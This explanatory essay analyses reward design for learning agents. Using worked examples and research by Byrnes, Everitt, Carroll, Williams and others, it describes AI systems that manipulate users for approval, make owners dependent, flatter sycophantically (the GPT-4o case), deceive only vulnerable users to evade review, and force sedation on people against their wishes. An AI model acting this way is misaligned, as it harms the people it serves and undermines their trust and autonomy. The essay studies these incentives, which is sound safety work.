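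Crude rewards can also turn out well. *Human-centric Dialog Training via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes chatbots that learned from several different signals. One was the length of the conversation. In a conversation of $N$ turns, the reward for turn $n$ was

$$\gamma^{N-n} N$$

so the final turn earned 10 in a ten-turn conversation and 20 in a twenty-turn one, whatever anyone had said. Another reward counted strings such as "ha" and "lol" in the user's replies. The chatbots that learned from laughter became extremely supportive and cheerful compared with the others.

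This is a counterexample to the claim that a cue-based reward must produce bad company. The household robot example would also lead us to expect this from a learner with few options. A more capable chatbot might discover that some people type "lol" when they are uncomfortable, or that it can ask them to type it.

### Whether scolding cancels the gain

A sensible objection is that children don't like being shouted at. Whatever attention the girl gets for breaking the vase, the scolding is unpleasant, and that should put her off. For many children it surely does. But the objection adds a second term to the reward function. If $A$ is attention, $S$ is 1 when someone scolds her and 0 otherwise, and $s$ is how unpleasant she finds it, her reward is now

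$$r = A - sS$$

We could not infer $s$, or even that such a term existed, from "likes social interaction". Whether scolding works depends on the size of $s$ and on what else the child could do. In the attention column for the household robot, breaking a vase scored 5, playing together 3, sitting nearby 1 and being apart 0. With the same scores for the girl, breaking the vase brings $5 - s$. Scolding then deters her when $s$ is more than 2 if someone will play with her, more than 4 if she can only sit beside a busy adult, and more than 5 if the alternative is no attention. The same scolding could therefore deter a child who has company but not one who is lonely.

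The new term might apply to more than scolding. Byrnes speculates, with low confidence, that some people find another person's attention overwhelming, in which case even a friendly look could produce negative reward.

A programmer could add a penalty for scolding, and Kingsford's function does something similar if the designer gives angry faces and voices a negative weight. But the code would have to recognise scolding from a tone or an expression, so a learner could avoid the penalty by upsetting people who hide their feelings well. It could also look for ways to get attention that nobody resents, such as pretending to be hurt or breaking the vase in a way that looks like an accident. It might hint that it has one more thing to say. In the experiments on goodbyes, that tactic kept people longest and angered hardly any of them. It might also flatter people, who often welcome the interruption.

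## Rewards for approval, and how they produce manipulation

A learner rewarded for approval, unlike one rewarded for attention, gains nothing by breaking a vase, because the owner's anger lowers its reward. But a person's approval depends on what they believe, feel and need, and a capable learner can change all of these. How it would do so depends on what "likes approval" means.

### Signals, feelings and beliefs

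Suppose the girl shows her aunt a drawing. The aunt is tired and finds it dull, but she smiles and says "lovely". Let $S$ be the strength of the approving signals she gives, $F$ how favourably she actually feels about the girl at that moment, and $B$ the girl's own estimate of $F$. The girl's reward could be any of

$$r = S \qquad\quad r = F \qquad\quad r = B$$

Usually $S$, $F$ and $B$ rise and fall together, so one word covers them well enough. With the dull drawing, $S$ is high, $F$ is lower, and $B$ depends on how well the girl reads her aunt. A capable learner would protect and fake different things under each reward:

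| Reward | What the learner would protect | What it would fake or change |
|---|---|---|
| Signals ($S$) | The supply of smiles, praise and ratings, and the sensor that records them | The signals, by begging for them, replaying them or pressing the rating button itself |
| The other person's feeling ($F$) | The person's good opinion of it | The person's knowledge, standards or mood, by hiding mistakes, flattering them or drugging them |
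| Its own belief ($B$) | Its confidence that people like it | Its own evidence, by avoiding critics or imagining admirers |

A reward for signals has the same weakness as a reward for eyes, because the learner may be able to get the signal without the person. A reward for the person's real feeling would make a forged rating worthless, but the code can't access the aunt's feelings, just as it couldn't access Rita's opinion. It has to use her signals or the learner's estimate of her feelings, so implementing $r = F$ means implementing $r = S$ or $r = B$.

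The estimate $B$ stays close to $F$ if the learner revises its model of people only when its predictions fail. The most reliable way to raise $B$ is then to make people feel more favourable. If reward can also change the model, the learner can raise $B$ by wishful thinking, for instance by interpreting a bored silence as awe. This is less dangerous to other people than manipulation, but a robot rewarded for imagined approval won't do much housework.

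Human approval-seeking seems to involve beliefs of this kind. In *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, Byrnes proposes that if you admire Tom, the thought of Tom admiring you is rewarding, roughly in proportion to how much you imagine he does. This holds even if the thought is implausible on reflection. Byrnes suspects that people sometimes upend their lives to impress idols who would not be impressed. He has since disowned most of that post, and he now attributes the wish for admiration to what he calls Approval Reward. His *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) describes this as reward for thinking that someone you regard as a friend feels good while thinking about you, and negative reward for thinking that they feel bad. The reward still depends on a thought about another person's feeling, and that thought may be mistaken.

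Even these three formulas may leave something out. In the comments under *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes imagines a mathematician who longs to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Someone offers to tell her the proof in secret and let her take all the credit. Her colleagues would praise her and really admire her, and she would correctly believe that they did, so $S$, $F$ and $B$ would all be high. Byrnes expects some people to accept, but he thinks many would feel little desire for admiration under false pretences. If he is right, their motivation also depends on what they think of the thing that others admire. That dependence could be part of the reward function or learned.

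### Why changing the person can pay

Let $x_t$ stand for everything about a person on day $t$ that affects their approval, such as their mood, their beliefs about the learner and how much they need it. The learner's action $a_t$ helps to determine the person's next state, and the reward depends on the state:

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, a_t) \qquad\quad r_t = g(x_t)$$

If $f$ depends on the action and $g$ depends on the state, the learner can get more reward by choosing actions for their effect on the person. A reward function and some skill at planning are enough for this, without any malice.

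The same argument applies to good behaviour. A robot that repairs a faulty boiler and tells its owner has changed $x$, because the owner is now warm and grateful. A robot that secretly breaks the boiler and then repairs it changes $x$ in much the same way, and can do so again next week. Under these formulas, both robots have a reason to influence the owner. Manipulation follows when influence that disregards the owner's interests takes less effort or works better than influence that serves them.

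Tom Everitt and colleagues have made the argument precise with causal diagrams. They draw arrows from each decision to whatever it affects, and from there to the reward. An agent can have an "instrumental control incentive" over something if a path of arrows runs from the decision, through that thing, to the reward. In one of their examples, a recommender system chooses posts, the posts affect a user's opinions, and the opinions affect what the user clicks on. A system rewarded for clicks may therefore have an incentive to change the user's opinions, depending on how strong these effects are.

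The diagrams also suggest a remedy. Designers could reward the system for the clicks that a model of the user's original opinions predicts. The reward would then not depend on the user's actual opinions, so changing them would bring no extra reward. But the model may be wrong from the start, and it becomes less accurate as the user changes for ordinary reasons.

A learner can influence what a person wants as well as what they believe. Suppose a man who values his independence buys a robot that gradually takes over his shopping, his letters and his friendships. A year later he adores the robot and dreads losing it. The robot has harmed him by the standards he had when he bought it, but has done him a great service by the standards he has now. Micah Carroll and colleagues compared several rules for deciding which preferences should count, and found that each rule either encouraged undesirable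 influence or made the system excessively cautious.

Byrnes applies the informal version of the argument to a proposal by David Silver and Richard Sutton, two pioneers of reinforcement learning. They suggest that a network could choose a powerful agent's reward function by combining measurable quantities, and that users could correct it by reporting how satisfied they are. Silver hopes that a system that understood people's signals of distress and happiness would change its plans as soon as they began to upset people. Byrnes replies that the agent could also get a higher score by forcing people to give positive feedback, or by modifying them to give more happiness signals and fewer distress signals. Silver says that he doesn't claim to have the answers and that the approach needs much more research.

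### Patience, skill and flattery

Whether manipulation pays can depend on how far ahead the learner looks. Suppose a household robot's reward is the number of approving remarks its owner makes. Honest help earns 3 a day. Alternatively, the robot could make its owner dependent on it, perhaps by reorganising the house and the bank accounts until nobody else can find anything. This earns nothing for the first 10 days, while the owner is merely annoyed, and 5 a day from then on. If $\gamma$ is the discount factor for one day, the totals are

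$$\text{honest help: } \frac{3}{1-\gamma} \qquad\quad \text{dependence: } \frac{5\gamma^{10}}{1-\gamma}$$

Dependence is worth more than honest help when $\gamma^{10} > 0.6$, which requires $\gamma$ above about 0.95. For a robot with $\gamma = 0.9$, honest help is worth 30 and dependence about 17, so the robot helps honestly. For a robot with $\gamma = 0.99$, honest help is worth 300 and dependence about 452, so the robot makes its owner dependent.

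An engineer could watch the robot with $\gamma = 0.9$ for years and see only honest help. If she then raised $\gamma$ to 0.99 so that the robot could plan better, its behavior would change even though its reward function hadn't. Good behavior in a short-sighted learner is therefore weak evidence of how a far-sighted one with the same reward function would behave.

Short trials can mislead her in the same way. Suppose the robot doesn't discount future reward, but counts only the reward it gets before a trial ends on day $T$. Honest help then yields $3T$ and dependence yields $5(T - 10)$, so dependence yields more only if the trial lasts more than 25 days. The robot would therefore behave honestly throughout a three-week trial.

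Skill matters as well as patience. Let $q$ be the chance that on day 10 the owner sees through the scheme and never approves of the robot again. Dependence is now the better choice only if

$$5(1-q)\gamma^{10} > 3$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, this requires $q$ to be below about 34%. A robot whose schemes fail half the time will help honestly no matter how patient it is, but one whose schemes fail a tenth of the time will not.

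The example also makes short-sighted learners look better than they are, because it leaves out flattery. If flattery earns 4 a day from the first day, it beats honest help at any discount factor. Making the owner dependent earns more than flattery only when $\gamma^{10} > 0.8$, which requires $\gamma$ above about 0.978. The robot with $\gamma = 0.9$ now flatters its owner, and the robot with $\gamma = 0.99$ still makes its owner dependent. Similarly, Byrnes's *Notes* predicts that an AI that wants immediate approval will become sycophantic, telling people what they want to hear, and that one that wants their eventual approval will brainwash them.

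One partial remedy is to give the learner only short-term rewards. Byrnes accepts that this might reduce its motive to take control of people, but it would also stop the learner from making good long-term plans, which are much of what Silver and Sutton want it for. DeepMind researchers have studied a similar technique, called MONA, which Byrnes considers too limiting for the powerful agents he has in mind.

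Another remedy is to delay approval. In the same comments, Byrnes discusses a button that a person presses to reward an AI. If people regret pressing it for plans that merely sounded good, they can wait until they have seen the results, or designers can add a way to undo a reward. This should remove much of the reward for flattery, provided the AI can learn from infrequent rewards. Byrnes thinks it would work well for a task such as earning money, where the owner can check a bank balance, but only until the AI can seize the button or brainwash the person who presses it. Waiting for regret also fails with the dependent owner, who is very pleased with the robot and has no regrets.

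### Byrnes's reconstruction of LeCun's social drives

LeCun's phrases about company, praise, joy and pain don't specify any code, so Byrnes's critique of LeCun sketches one way to implement them. Programmers first record what a robot sees and hears while it does more or less random things. They then pay people to look at frames from the video and answer five questions on a scale from 1 to 10:

- Is the robot interacting with humans?
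- Are nearby humans experiencing joy?
- Is the robot in the company of humans?
- Is a human praising the robot?
- Is a human in pain?

The programmers combine the answers in a weighted average, with a negative weight on pain. They train a neural network to predict this average for any frame, freeze the network, and install it in the intrinsic cost module. Byrnes calls this network the Prosociality Score Model. He admits that he is guessing and that LeCun may have meant something else.

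Byrnes then imagines the robot strapping people into beds and giving them endless morphine and heroin. The delirious people repeatedly thank the robot for keeping the drip running. He scores the scene 10 out of 10 for interaction, joy, company and praise, and 0 for pain. With equal weights, adding the first four scores and subtracting the last gives 40. A pleasant evening with friends might get 9 for interaction, 7 for joy, 10 for company, 2 for praise and 1 for pain, for a total of 27.

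This can happen even if the network makes no mistakes. A conscientious rater who saw the sedated people and could answer only those five questions would probably give similar scores. The questions don't cover whether the people consented, whether they are healthy or what they would otherwise be doing with their lives. A network that predicted the raters' answers more accurately would still give the drip the higher score.

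Byrnes allows that the robot might not do this, because a learner chooses plans with its value function, which can give a plan a low rating even if the plan would bring a great deal of reward. He isn't trying to get heroin, for example, although his reward function would presumably respond to it. But he sees no strong reason to expect the robot's value function to prevent this behavior, and he guesses that some failure of this general type is fairly likely.

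Byrnes also identifies two places where the system may generalize wrongly from familiar cases to unfamiliar ones. One is the score model, which has learned from a limited set of labelled frames. Byrnes imagines a robot that enjoys films of happy people because they happen to trigger the model. The robot starts to edit its own films and finds that certain odd textures produce enormous scores. Machine-learning researchers call such inputs adversarial examples and usually have to search for them on purpose. Here the robot does the searching, because its reward depends on the score.

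The other place is the critic, the part of LeCun's design that serves as a value function. It has learned from the costs of past situations and must estimate the costs of untried plans. If it wrongly rates a strange plan as very good, a robot that considers many plans is likely to find and choose it. People would say the robot had exploited an error, even though its own evaluation would rate the plan highly.

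### Could the score use the robot's understanding?

Some readers thought Byrnes had made the design needlessly crude. One objected that Byrnes's score model takes raw pixels as input, whereas LeCun's module takes its input from perception and a world model. That input could help the score model distinguish films of happy people from actual happy people. A robot that understands what a film is would represent the two differently, so the score model could learn to reward only the actual happy people.

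Byrnes agrees that the score model might then generalize better, though he doubts that the problem would disappear. He also thinks the labels would be much harder to get right, because raters would have to judge the robot's internal representations, including how it is thinking about a scene. If someone feels physically well but is distressed, the right score might depend on which of these the robot is thinking about, and a rater can't easily tell that from a long list of numbers. The changing world model is also still a problem, because the frozen module would keep interpreting the world model's representations in the old way.

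A better world model would do little to help the sedated people. The robot would correctly represent that there are people in the beds, that they feel euphoric and that they are thanking it, and its score would be as high as before.

One commenter suggested treating "frozen" as a matter of degree. The upper levels of the world model could learn so slowly that they would hardly change over five years, giving the cost module, the engineers' tools and the public's understanding of the machine time to keep up. That might reduce the mismatch, but it would also reduce the advantage of having a machine that learns.

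Updating the score model as well would bring a different risk. Byrnes's *Notes* describes a dilemma for any system that learns good and bad from labels. If designers keep updating it, new technology will eventually produce situations where the labels no longer match what the designers wanted. If they stop, the world and the AI's understanding of it will change until the old lessons no longer mean what they did. Byrnes finds both options unattractive but leans towards continuing to update, because people's own values work that way.

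*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023), a longer reply named after LeCun's architecture, proposes an "Altruism Controller" that would track how much of a plan's appeal comes from social terms, such as other people's joy, and how much from terms such as battery power. The controller could allow a selfish choice about how to move an arm, but it would make the robot plan again if a plan for the whole day seemed unusually selfish for its context. The reply acknowledges that the controller could fail or that the robot could tamper with it.

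The controller would also approve the sedation plan, which would count as exceptionally altruistic because nearly all of its appeal comes from interaction, joy, company and praise. The controller could detect a robot that neglects its social rewards, but the problem here is a robot that pursues them very well.

The same reply suggests adding further critics that learn to judge whether a plan is consistent with human standards in ethics, psychology, science and other disciplines. A critic that understood medical ethics well would presumably reject the drip. Byrnes answers that he has no idea what code would produce such a critic. To set aside the proposal's concern that humans disagree about these standards, he supposes that only one woman's opinions, Alice's, matter, and says he still wouldn't know what code to write.

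### Training language models on users' approval

Researchers can already test whether a reward for approval teaches a model to manipulate people. In 2024, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models to get good feedback from users simulated by another language model. The conversations included therapy-style chats and help with bookings. The models learned to manipulate and deceive the simulated users when doing so brought better feedback.

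In one version of the experiment, only a small minority of the simulated users responded well to manipulation. The model learned to recognise these users from what they wrote and manipulated them, but treated the other users properly. An engineer who read a random sample of conversations could easily have concluded that the model was safe. The researchers also tried adding safety training and using another model to filter out bad conversations. This sometimes helped, but in other cases the model learned subtler forms of manipulation.

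The researchers wrote some of the simulated users to be vulnerable, so we can't tell from the experiment how many real people would respond the same way. It does show that a model can become manipulative without planning months ahead, if feedback rewards different tactics with different people and the model can tell those people apart.

A milder problem arose with real users in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version praised users' ideas and agreed with them so excessively that OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI later said it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

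This resembles the household robot with a mixed reward, which flatters once approval has too much weight. Before the release, some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but users in a small trial seemed to like it. The trial was unlikely to reveal the problem, because it measured users' approval, which the new model was better at winning.

Neither case involves the kind of learner that worries Byrnes most, an agent that learns almost entirely from reward. Byrnes thinks that language models usually seem nice because they imitate human writing, and he doesn't expect such an agent to become nice that way. For that agent, these results indicate which way a reward for approval would push its behavior, but not how far.

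### Pride and imagined admirers

People want approval, but most don't brainwash their friends to get it. This may be because they can't, or because human Approval Reward produces motives that a reward for smiles or ratings would not. In his *Notes*, Byrnes argues both sides through an imaginary pessimist and an imaginary optimist, and says he went back and forth for a long time.

The pessimist assumes that people try to maximise their prestige. A superintelligent AI with that motive would turn humans into adoring fans, then alter their brains so they could adore it even more. On this view, approval produces cooperation only among people of roughly equal power, who can catch and shame one another.

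The pessimist uses honesty as an example. When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he imagines being caught and feels ashamed. He feels this shame because being caught is at least faintly plausible. A sufficiently powerful AI could devise lies that nobody could ever discover, so imagining being caught would no longer restrain it. In the example of the dependent owner, this corresponds to $q$ falling to zero.

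The optimist replies that Approval Reward also produces pride. If a girl gets reward when her aunt approves of her, the thought of her aunt's approval can become rewarding too, even when her aunt will never find out what she did. The girl may come to think of herself as the sort of person her aunt would admire, and feel good when she lives up to that. People can care in the same way about how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character. A learner that cares about a cartoon character's approval has no reason to manipulate the character into liking it, because the character isn't real.

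The pessimist points out that some people write themselves into fan fiction, where the hero compliments them. The optimist dismisses this as very uncommon, but that answer is inadequate because a learner rewarded by imagined approval has some control over whom it imagines and what they approve of. People who have behaved badly often imagine a sympathetic audience, and the imagined idols in Byrnes's earlier post approve of decisions that the real people wouldn't care about. Rewarding imagined approval removes the incentive to manipulate real admirers, but imagined ones may be easier to please.

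For that reason, the pessimist thinks pride needs occasional contact with real people who might notice bad behaviour. People deprived of company tend to start behaving strangely or badly, and so do people with unchecked power. The optimist's counterexample is Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for about 30 years and, in the optimist's opinion, stayed fairly sane and humble. One politician is weak evidence, especially since the optimist concedes that Lee never had absolute power. The optimist also suggests that the need for contact may depend on some setting in the brain that programmers could change in an AI, though this is only a possibility.

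The optimist has a better argument, which comes from Byrnes's account of his own honesty. Byrnes worries about being caught in a lie even by someone who wouldn't much mind. Yet he is quite willing to disagree with people in public when he is confident he is right, even though he knows they will think less of him. If he simply wanted approval, he should worry less about the lie and avoid the disagreement. He concludes that he takes pride in being honest and correct. This evidence is one man's introspection, and he describes himself as more scrupulous about honesty and more neurotic than average, but many readers will recognise the pattern.

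Byrnes concludes that some virtuous motives can survive a large difference in power, but that they don't arise automatically. The outcome depends partly on how the learner comes to be proud of some things and not others.

### Seeming honest and being honest

Suppose programmers make an AI want the approval of one trustworthy man, Hugh. They can single him out fairly easily, perhaps with software that recognises him on video, but they can't easily choose which of his standards the AI will adopt. Hugh approves of honest answers, but also of some mistaken answers that sound honest. His expression of approval is the only thing common to all the rewarded occasions. Byrnes therefore expects the AI to learn to seem like the sort of AI Hugh would approve of, whether or not it is one.

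He also thinks that seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest. A learner that predicts Hugh's next reaction has to model how its words will strike him, because that affects what he does immediately. Whether the words are true may not affect his reaction until much later, if at all. If an AI learns to seem honest first, there may be no good time to stop training it after it becomes sincerely good but before it learns to cheat.

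Byrnes prefers another route, in which pride grows out of something the learner already enjoys. In his example, Bob loves the taste of wine and comes to admire people who know a lot about it. Because Bob wants the approval of people he admires, he becomes proud of his own expertise. Similarly, an AI that disliked confusion and enjoyed understanding things might admire people who explain them clearly, and then take pride in being clear and truthful itself.

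Byrnes is unsure how this works in people, and his pessimist calls it a "convoluted Rube Goldberg plan". It also depends on more than Approval Reward. Bob's pride comes from both wine and approval, and the AI's honesty would come partly from a dislike of confusion.

### Can early training prevent manipulation?

Another reply to the argument that rewards for approval produce manipulation is that an AI in training is weak at first. If it tries to force or trick people into approving of it, they will notice and give it negative feedback. By the time it could succeed, it may have learned to dislike the idea. A commenter under Byrnes's post on Silver and Sutton thinks AI researchers could reasonably make this reply, but expects training to go wrong in other ways.

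People who avoid addictive drugs are a good precedent for the reply. Many of them know that a drug would feel wonderful but still refuse to try it, so their value functions never learn how rewarding it is. Similarly, an AI that had acquired an aversion to manipulating people might never discover how much reward manipulation would bring.

Byrnes answers with an example from chess. A program soon learns that losing its queen is bad, but a strong program still learns to sacrifice the queen when that wins the game. He expects powerful future learners to explore widely in the same way and to revise early lessons that reduce their reward. But he recognises that a learner can't revise a lesson if it deliberately avoids the situations that would correct it, as the people who refuse drugs do, and that it may have no chance to revise one if it has already done something irreversible.

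The disagreement therefore depends partly on what the AI learns from its early punishments. As with the penalty for lying, people can punish only what they detect, so the AI's early failures are consistent with both "manipulating people is bad" and "manipulating people clumsily is bad". An AI that learns the first rule may refuse even to consider a scheme that would work. An AI that learns the second will estimate $q$ for each new scheme, and as its skill improves, more of its estimates will fall below 34%.

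## Rewards for other people's wellbeing

A robot that gets reward from its owner's wellbeing has no reason to break a vase or to praise a bad novel. If it repairs the heating while the owner is out, it gets its reward even if nobody learns of the repair. If it secretly breaks the boiler to earn thanks for mending it, its reward falls because it knows that the owner spent a night in the cold.

The difficulty is computing the number. As with approval, the code has no access to other people's minds, so the best available input is what the learner believes about them. If $\hat h_i$ is the learner's estimate of how well person $i$ is doing, the reward could be

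$$r = \sum_i k_i \hat h_i$$

where $k_i$ is how much that person counts. To turn this into code, a programmer must decide what $\hat h_i$ measures, find it among the learner's own thoughts, and choose who gets a $k_i$ above zero.

### Rewards that depend on thoughts

Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on visible actions and the state of the outside world. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), he says that almost all reward functions in the AI literature are behaviorist. Rewards for curiosity are an exception, and he thinks human social drives are another. If someone important makes a confusing remark, and an hour later you realise it was a compliment, you get the reward when you realise this, although nothing around you has changed.

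He explains with spiders why a brain might need such rewards. Genes can build a circuit that detects a large spider in view and issues negative reward. They can't build one that detects a spider behind the sofa, which is just as dangerous. A learner that has met visible spiders will at first dislike the thought of a hidden one too, because the two thoughts have so much in common. But if the hidden spider never produces negative reward, the dislike will fade. Let $V$ be the learned value of the thought, and update it after each occurrence by

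$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha(r - V)$$

If $V$ starts at −10, $\alpha$ is 0.1 and $r$ is 0, then $V$ is about −1.2 after 20 such thoughts. The learner could stop minding a spider by closing its eyes. Similarly, a girl who got sympathetic reward only from faces in front of her would soon stop minding that her aunt was in hospital.

Byrnes's solution is "generalization upstream of the reward signals". A learned circuit detects that the hidden spider resembles the visible one and triggers real negative reward, perhaps −8, whenever the thought of the hidden one occurs. $V$ then settles near −8.

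### Byrnes's Sympathy Reward

In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes (2025) uses "Sympathy Reward" to mean both the pleasure people get from thinking that someone they like feels good and the displeasure they get from thinking that the person feels bad. His *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) sketches a hypothesized mechanism.

The process starts with Byrnes's person detector, which turns the girl's attention to her aunt when the aunt limps into the room. The detector also switches on a signal that Byrnes calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag. A conspecific is a member of the same species.

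The girl then briefly echoes her aunt's feeling. Normally, the parts of her cortex that represent bodily feelings have to match what her own body is doing. Byrnes proposes that the flag suspends this requirement for a fraction of a second. Because she is attending to her aunt, those parts come to represent whatever feeling fits her aunt, which in this case is pain. A second circuit, a "short-term predictor", has learned over the girl's life to translate such representations into signals that the steering subsystem can use. It learns only while she is attending to her own body, so it has learned from her own pains and pleasures. It now responds to her aunt's apparent pain as it would to the girl's own, and signals displeasure.

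This would solve the problem of Rita, at least for feelings. The genome doesn't need to specify which neurons will come to represent an aunt's pain, because the girl's own pain has already supplied the label.

The steering subsystem then combines the signals. If the flag is on and the predictor signals displeasure, someone else must be feeling bad. Byrnes draws a circuit and gives no equation, but a simple version would be

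$$r = a \, f \, g \, p$$

Here $p$ is the predicted pleasure, negative for displeasure, and $g$ is 1 when the flag is on and 0 otherwise. The arousal $a$ reflects how important the encounter feels, so a boss's mood may matter more than a neighbour's. $f$ runs from −1 for an enemy to +1 for a friend. When $f$ is negative, another person's pain is rewarding, a spiteful response that Byrnes would leave out of an AI.

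Finally, further predictors learn when these signals tend to occur and can set them off by themselves. The girl can then feel bad about her aunt's knee after her aunt has gone home. (When the aunt is thinking about the girl, the same circuit produces Approval Reward.)

Byrnes says he is very sure about the detectors and the predictors, fairly comfortable with the echo, and much less sure about how the circuit combines them. The neural evidence is similarly uneven. Almost all animals have innate behaviours towards their own species, so they must have some way to detect other members of it, and Byrnes places the visual part in or near the superior colliculus, a region of the midbrain. The locus coeruleus, a cluster of about 30,000 neurons that controls arousal, can change its activity within half a second, which is fast enough for the role of $a$. But he can only guess where the flag is, and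 he doesn't know where the brain would compute $f$ or which chemical signals would suspend attention to the body.

Experiments on rats are consistent with the sketch but don't confirm it. Rats will choose the arm of a maze that helps another rat, and they free trapped rats, but only when they feel friendly towards them. Byrnes points out that rats might simply find a happy squeak rewarding to hear. A reward for that sound would then explain the behaviour without any echo.

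To build Sympathy Reward into an AI, programmers would have to label the AI's concepts of human feelings. In his *Notes*, Byrnes considers giving the AI humanlike emotions and copying the biological scheme. He leans towards letting it watch a lot of video of people, then searching its learned model for concepts of emotion and labelling them by hand. Nobody has a detailed model of human emotions, which would help with either approach.

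### Observing hunger and sharing it

Yoshida and Man (2024) tested a much simpler version in simulation in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*. They asked whether a learner will help another agent if it only knows about that agent's need, or whether the need must also affect the learner's own reward. They based the simulation on an experiment in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, has food and at each step either eats it or passes it to the Partner, which cannot get food on its own. Each agent's energy is either high or low. High energy drops to low with a probability of 0.1 per step, and only food restores it. The run ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps.

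Each agent has a "drive", $D$, which is about 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.00 when it is low. The Possessor's reward is proportional to the fall in its drive:

$$r_{t+1} = \beta(D_t - D_{t+1})$$

Some Possessors could observe the Partner's energy. Others could not, but had the Partner's drive coupled to their own:

$$D = D_{\text{possessor}} + 0.5\,D_{\text{partner}}$$

Under this formula, relieving the Possessor's own hunger lowers its drive by about 2.94, and relieving the Partner's hunger lowers the Possessor's drive by half as much. A third group had both observation and coupling, and a fourth had neither.

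In 20 runs per condition, only the coupled Possessors learned to share enough food to keep both agents alive. Those that couldn't see the Partner's energy overfed it to be safe, while those that could were better at passing food when the Partner needed it.

Observation was bound to fail in this setting. Yoshida and Man point out that passing food always carries a risk of going hungry. The Possessor also loses nothing when the Partner starves and the run ends, because a well-fed agent has no further drive reduction to gain. In a harder test, both agents were in an open field, where an accident could leave either one unable to move until the other brought food. Each might have gained from rescuing the other, but again only coupled agents learned to help.

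These agents had direct access to each other's energy, which people and animals do not have. Yoshida and Man (*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, 2025) replaced this access with "expressions", sets of five numbers that a fixed network computes from an agent's energy. The Possessor trains a decoder to estimate its own energy from its own expression, then applies the decoder to the Partner's expression, much as Byrnes's predictor applies what it learned from one's own body to someone else. The table gives the average number of steps that both agents survived in a small grid world, with 95% confidence intervals.

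| Possessor | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Observes the raw expression | 356 ± 29 | 368 ± 31 |
| Observes the decoded energy | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
| Coupled only | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
| Coupled, observes the raw expression | 2,625 ± 499 | 1,125 ± 802 |
| Coupled, observes the decoded energy | 2,812 ± 368 | 1,182 ± 791 |

Energy in the grid world falls by 0.003 per step, and the run ends when it reaches −1. A Partner that started at the ideal level of 0 and never ate would last about 333 steps, so the Possessors that only observed gave their Partners little or no help.

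The results with untrained decoders surprised Yoshida and Man, who have no firm explanation for them. A Possessor coupled to a more or less random function of the Partner's expression still kept the Partner alive much longer than an uncoupled Possessor did, though less reliably. Perhaps even a poor proxy for need can produce useful help in a world with only five positions and one kind of food.

The decoder depends on both agents having the same expression network, so a robot cannot learn what a human grimace means from its own face. The simulation also does not address what wellbeing is, since each agent's wellbeing is a single number with a known ideal value.

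### Competing measures of wellbeing

Suppose the robot's owner has a bad knee and has entered a marathon. He planned to train at six this morning, but it is wet out and he would like to stay in bed. If wellbeing means pleasure now, the robot should let him sleep. If it means satisfied preferences, the robot should probably wake him, although it needs a rule for weighing his wish to run the race against his wish to stay in bed. If it means health, the robot might cancel his entry. If it means freedom from distress, the robot might give him a strong painkiller and not mention the knee. Friends who all cared about him could disagree about which of these to do.

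Freedom from distress has another odd property. If $d_i$ is person $i$'s distress, the reward

$$r = -\sum_i d_i$$

can never rise above zero, and it reaches zero when everyone is unconscious or nobody exists.

Byrnes's circuit would reduce the ambiguity, though perhaps not in the way a designer would want. The steering subsystem has signals for things like pain and arousal but none for health or satisfied preferences, so these affect Sympathy Reward only through how the other person seems to feel. If a friend is cheerful because he doesn't know that his business partner is robbing him, the circuit produces positive reward.

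*Social drives 1* describes similar mistakes in people. Sympathy can lead us to make someone feel better today in ways that leave them worse off later or harm a third person. We also tend to want others to be in situations that we would enjoy ourselves. And a good actor can exploit a sympathetic person by faking the right emotions.

### Pleasure against people's wishes

In his *Notes*, Byrnes considers a very capable AI with Sympathy Reward and no other social drive. He expects it to try to maximize pleasure and minimize displeasure, regardless of what people want. It might put everyone on heroin drips, like the robot in his critique of LeCun, or kill us all and fill the universe with "hedonium", hypothetical matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible.

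The AI is right about how the sedated people feel, so one cannot blame poor measurement here, as one could blame the raters' five crude questions in the case of LeCun's robot. The people's earlier objections count only as a short period of displeasure before a very long period of bliss.

Byrnes thinks that people feel a weak version of the same pull. Sympathy gives us some motive to slip an antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink, or to end a struggle that the friend finds meaningful, and he suggests that it once gave people a motive to perform lobotomies. Usually Approval Reward outweighs this motive, and we respect the friend's wishes.

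His imaginary optimist hopes to reproduce that balance in an AI. An extremely strong Sympathy Reward would make the AI force bliss on everyone, and an extremely weak one would have no effect. The optimist argues that some range of strengths in between should do some good without overwhelming everything else. The pessimist accepts this but notes that nobody knows where the range is.

The range may also shrink as the AI's options improve. Let ordinary help raise people's pleasure by $g$ and forced bliss raise it by $G$. Let $w$ be the strength of Sympathy Reward, and $C$ the strength of the AI's other motives against using force. The AI sticks to ordinary help if

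$$w(G - g) < C$$

With $w = 1$, $g = 3$ and $C = 20$, the AI has no incentive to use a drug with $G = 10$. If someone invents a drug with $G = 1000$, $w$ has to be below about 0.02 to prevent its use, and ordinary help is then worth only 0.06 to the AI, which may be too little to motivate it. The optimist could propose making $C$ grow with the seriousness of the violation, or treating respect for people's wishes as a veto. Either would help, but the designer would have to build it in addition to Sympathy Reward.

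### Whom the reward counts

In Byrnes's circuit, a person's wellbeing doesn't affect the reward unless that person triggers the flag. *Social drives 1* lists several reasons you might feel no sympathy for someone who is suffering. You may not be thinking about him, or you may be looking at him without reacting to him as a person, for instance because you are staring at a deformity. You may see him as an enemy or as unimportant, or wrongly believe that he is fine. Byrnes's example of the result is indifference to the suffering of slaves.

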